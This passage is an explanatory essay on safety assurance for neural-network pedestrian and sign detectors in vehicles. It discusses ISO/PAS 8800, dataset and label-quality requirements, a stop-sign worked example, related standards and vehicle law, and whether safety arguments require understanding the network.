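They must also test the network against its safety requirements, with pass and fail criteria for each test. If the network meets a requirement only under some conditions, they must report this to the engineers responsible for the rest of the vehicle. For example, a supplier would have to tell those engineers if it knew that its detector missed people wearing reflective strips.

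Abbaspour and colleagues list the properties that safe data should have under the specification, including accuracy, completeness, independence, representativeness and traceability. Independence rules out splitting one video, or one set of streets, between the training and test data. To find shortcomings, they suggest methods that safety engineers already know, such as a hazard and operability study, in which a team applies guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of the dataset. For the braking system, "no" might lead the team to ask whether any group of pedestrians has no labels, and "less" whether there are too few images from unlit roads.

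Such a study is limited by what the team can imagine, while a fault tree is limited by the network's opacity. Abbaspour and colleagues trace a hazard one step past the missing bounding box, to a cause such as a lack of pedestrian examples. But nobody can trace through the network whether the missing examples caused it to miss a particular person. To test that, engineers would have to add the examples, retrain the network and see whether it now detects the person.

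Their sample tests also show how easily a dataset can satisfy a requirement without serving its purpose. One requirement calls for at least 10,000 annotated images. A dataset fails if it has only 9,999 images, or if only 9,999 of its 10,000 images are annotated, but it would pass with 10,000 badly annotated images. Catching bad annotations would take a separate requirement with a permitted error rate and a sample size.

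Methods for explaining networks play a small part in the specification. An ISO draft from August 2024 lists saliency maps and interpretable features in an annex of possible measures, along with redundancy, calibration and the handling of out-of-distribution data. The annex is informative, so it offers guidance but imposes no requirements. Another informative annex gives an example assurance argument and marks where developers should justify their confidence in an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. A label audit belongs in one of these places, beside the test result that depends on it.

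ISO lists the specification as due for revision, and a series of full International Standards is to follow. On 7 October 2026, the committee registered Part 1, on definitions, and Part 2, on general requirements, of ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. Part 2 is meant to apply to any AI technology, with later parts adding detail for methods such as machine learning. Work on a technical report, ISO's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, began in June 2026. That report would be a suitable place to set out agreed ways to measure label quality, though its title does not mention them.

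### Following the specification for a stop sign

Hawkins works through the example of a network that recognises traffic signs, starting with a limit on how many stop signs a vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. Engineers use the expected number of signs, the camera's frame rate and the braking distance to turn this limit into a requirement that the network detect a stop sign in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of it.

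That step assumes that misses are spread across the signs. A network that misses each sign in about one image in 20 reaches 95%, and the vehicle has many other chances to see the sign. A network also reaches 95% if it recognises 19 out of 20 signs in every image but never recognises the twentieth, which may be faded or half covered by a branch. The vehicle then drives past one stop sign in 20. A limit for sequences of images, like the one for SMIRK, would distinguish the two cases.

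The network must then achieve a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Hawkins points out that engineers must justify this threshold by showing that meeting it also satisfies the original limits on misses, false detections and position. Because average precision combines all three, a network could improve on one and get worse on another without changing its score.

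People produce most of the labels in the example, and Hawkins notes that errors become more likely as the labelling team grows. The sample accuracy requirement is that each box must contain the whole sign, even where part of it is hidden. To provide evidence of this, the developer trains all annotators before they start and checks the boxes in random samples of the labelled data.

These measures are sensible, but the example gives neither a sample size nor an acceptable error rate, so an assessor could not tell whether the check had succeeded. The requirement and the check also cover only existing boxes. A real safety case would also need a limit on missing labels, for example at most 1 in 1,000 signs above a certain size, and a search of randomly chosen images to check that the limit is met.

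The verification is stronger. People who took no part in development assemble the verification data and add conditions that are hard for human drivers or earlier automated systems, such as fog combined with poor light and a partly hidden sign. The developer then increases artificial haze step by step to find where the network falls below 0.90. The chosen model stays above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 on the test's scale. Engineers can find that limit without understanding the network, and the vehicle can take it into account, as long as artificial haze affects the network much as real fog does.

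### Other standards and vehicle law

ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI inside a vehicle and leaves whole-vehicle hazard analysis to other documents. One of these is ISO/TS 5083, on automated driving systems, which according to ISO has an annex that applies ISO/PAS 8800 to such systems. UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous products, also centres on a safety case and an independent assessment of it, and sets no pass/fail criteria for perception networks.

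Vehicle law mostly deals with opacity and label errors indirectly, by testing how the finished car behaves. The US rule on automatic emergency braking prescribes such tests, and a car that stops for the test dummy passes regardless of how its developer labelled the training images. United Nations Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires an audit of the manufacturer's safety concept as well as driving tests. The auditor can ask about labels, but needs to know enough to choose the right questions.

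The European Union's AI Act of 2024 explicitly requires the data behind high-risk AI systems to be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible", and the systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. As adopted, the act does not apply these duties directly to vehicles covered by the EU's type-approval law, but it obliges the European Commission to take them into account in future vehicle rules. If those rules keep the phrase "to the best extent possible", manufacturers would still have to argue what error rate is acceptable.

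### Does a sound argument require understanding?

The argument for requiring engineers to understand the network is that road conditions differ from test conditions. A test shows how the detector performed on certain images, and engineers use the safety case to argue that it will perform similarly on others. Unless they know what the detector relies on, they can't tell which differences between those images matter. Abbaspour and colleagues count unpredictable errors from spurious correlations among the main difficulties in verification, and say that the lack of explainability makes them worse. Abrecht and colleagues stress that the right remedy also depends on the cause. For example, if a detector fails on reflective strips, adding ordinary night images to the training data won't fix the problem.

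No available method lets engineers understand the calculations of a large perception network. A rule that demanded this understanding would either ban such networks, including those that make cars brake for pedestrians whom drivers have overlooked, or reward the developers with the most convincing heat maps. Engineers can also include experiments in the safety case that do not require them to interpret the network's calculations, such as the paired recordings with and without reflective strips.

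One argument for accepting containment and process evidence as sufficient is that engineers have long built reliable systems from unreliable parts. On this view, the detector may fail for unknown reasons as long as radar, a monitor or the driver catches the failure, and trained annotators, independent test data and traceable requirements keep failures rare. ISO/PAS 8800 is close to this position. It requires developers to justify their choice of technology and argue that their protective measures work, but none of the requirements that Hawkins restates obliges them to explain individual outputs.

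This position relies on process evidence and containment, and both have problems. Process evidence records what people did, but well-trained annotators who follow a bad rule will leave out the same construction workers every time. Containment depends on the second channel succeeding where the first fails, and an engineer who does not know why the first fails has no particular reason to expect that.

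Testing can help show how often two perception channels miss the same pedestrians. If the first channel misses 1 in 1,000 pedestrians, a test with 30,000 of them should yield about 30 misses. If the second channel detected all 30, the carmaker could claim with 95% confidence that this channel misses no more than about 10% of the pedestrians the first misses, so that both miss at most about 1 in 10,000. To support a joint rate of 1 in a million, the carmaker would need the second channel to detect all of about 3,000 pedestrians missed by the first. That would take a test with about 3 million pedestrians, labelled independently of both channels. Choosing difficult scenes would produce misses faster, but the result would apply only to scenes of that kind.

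A carmaker can therefore support a moderate claim without understanding either network. For a claim of 1 in a million, it will rarely have enough data, so it has to explain why the two channels should miss different pedestrians. It can point to separate sensors, separate training images and separately produced labels, all of which an assessor can check. Whether the moderate claim is enough depends on what else could prevent a collision when the system misses a pedestrian. With emergency braking, an attentive driver has usually seen the person too and can brake, but a driverless car has no driver to do so.
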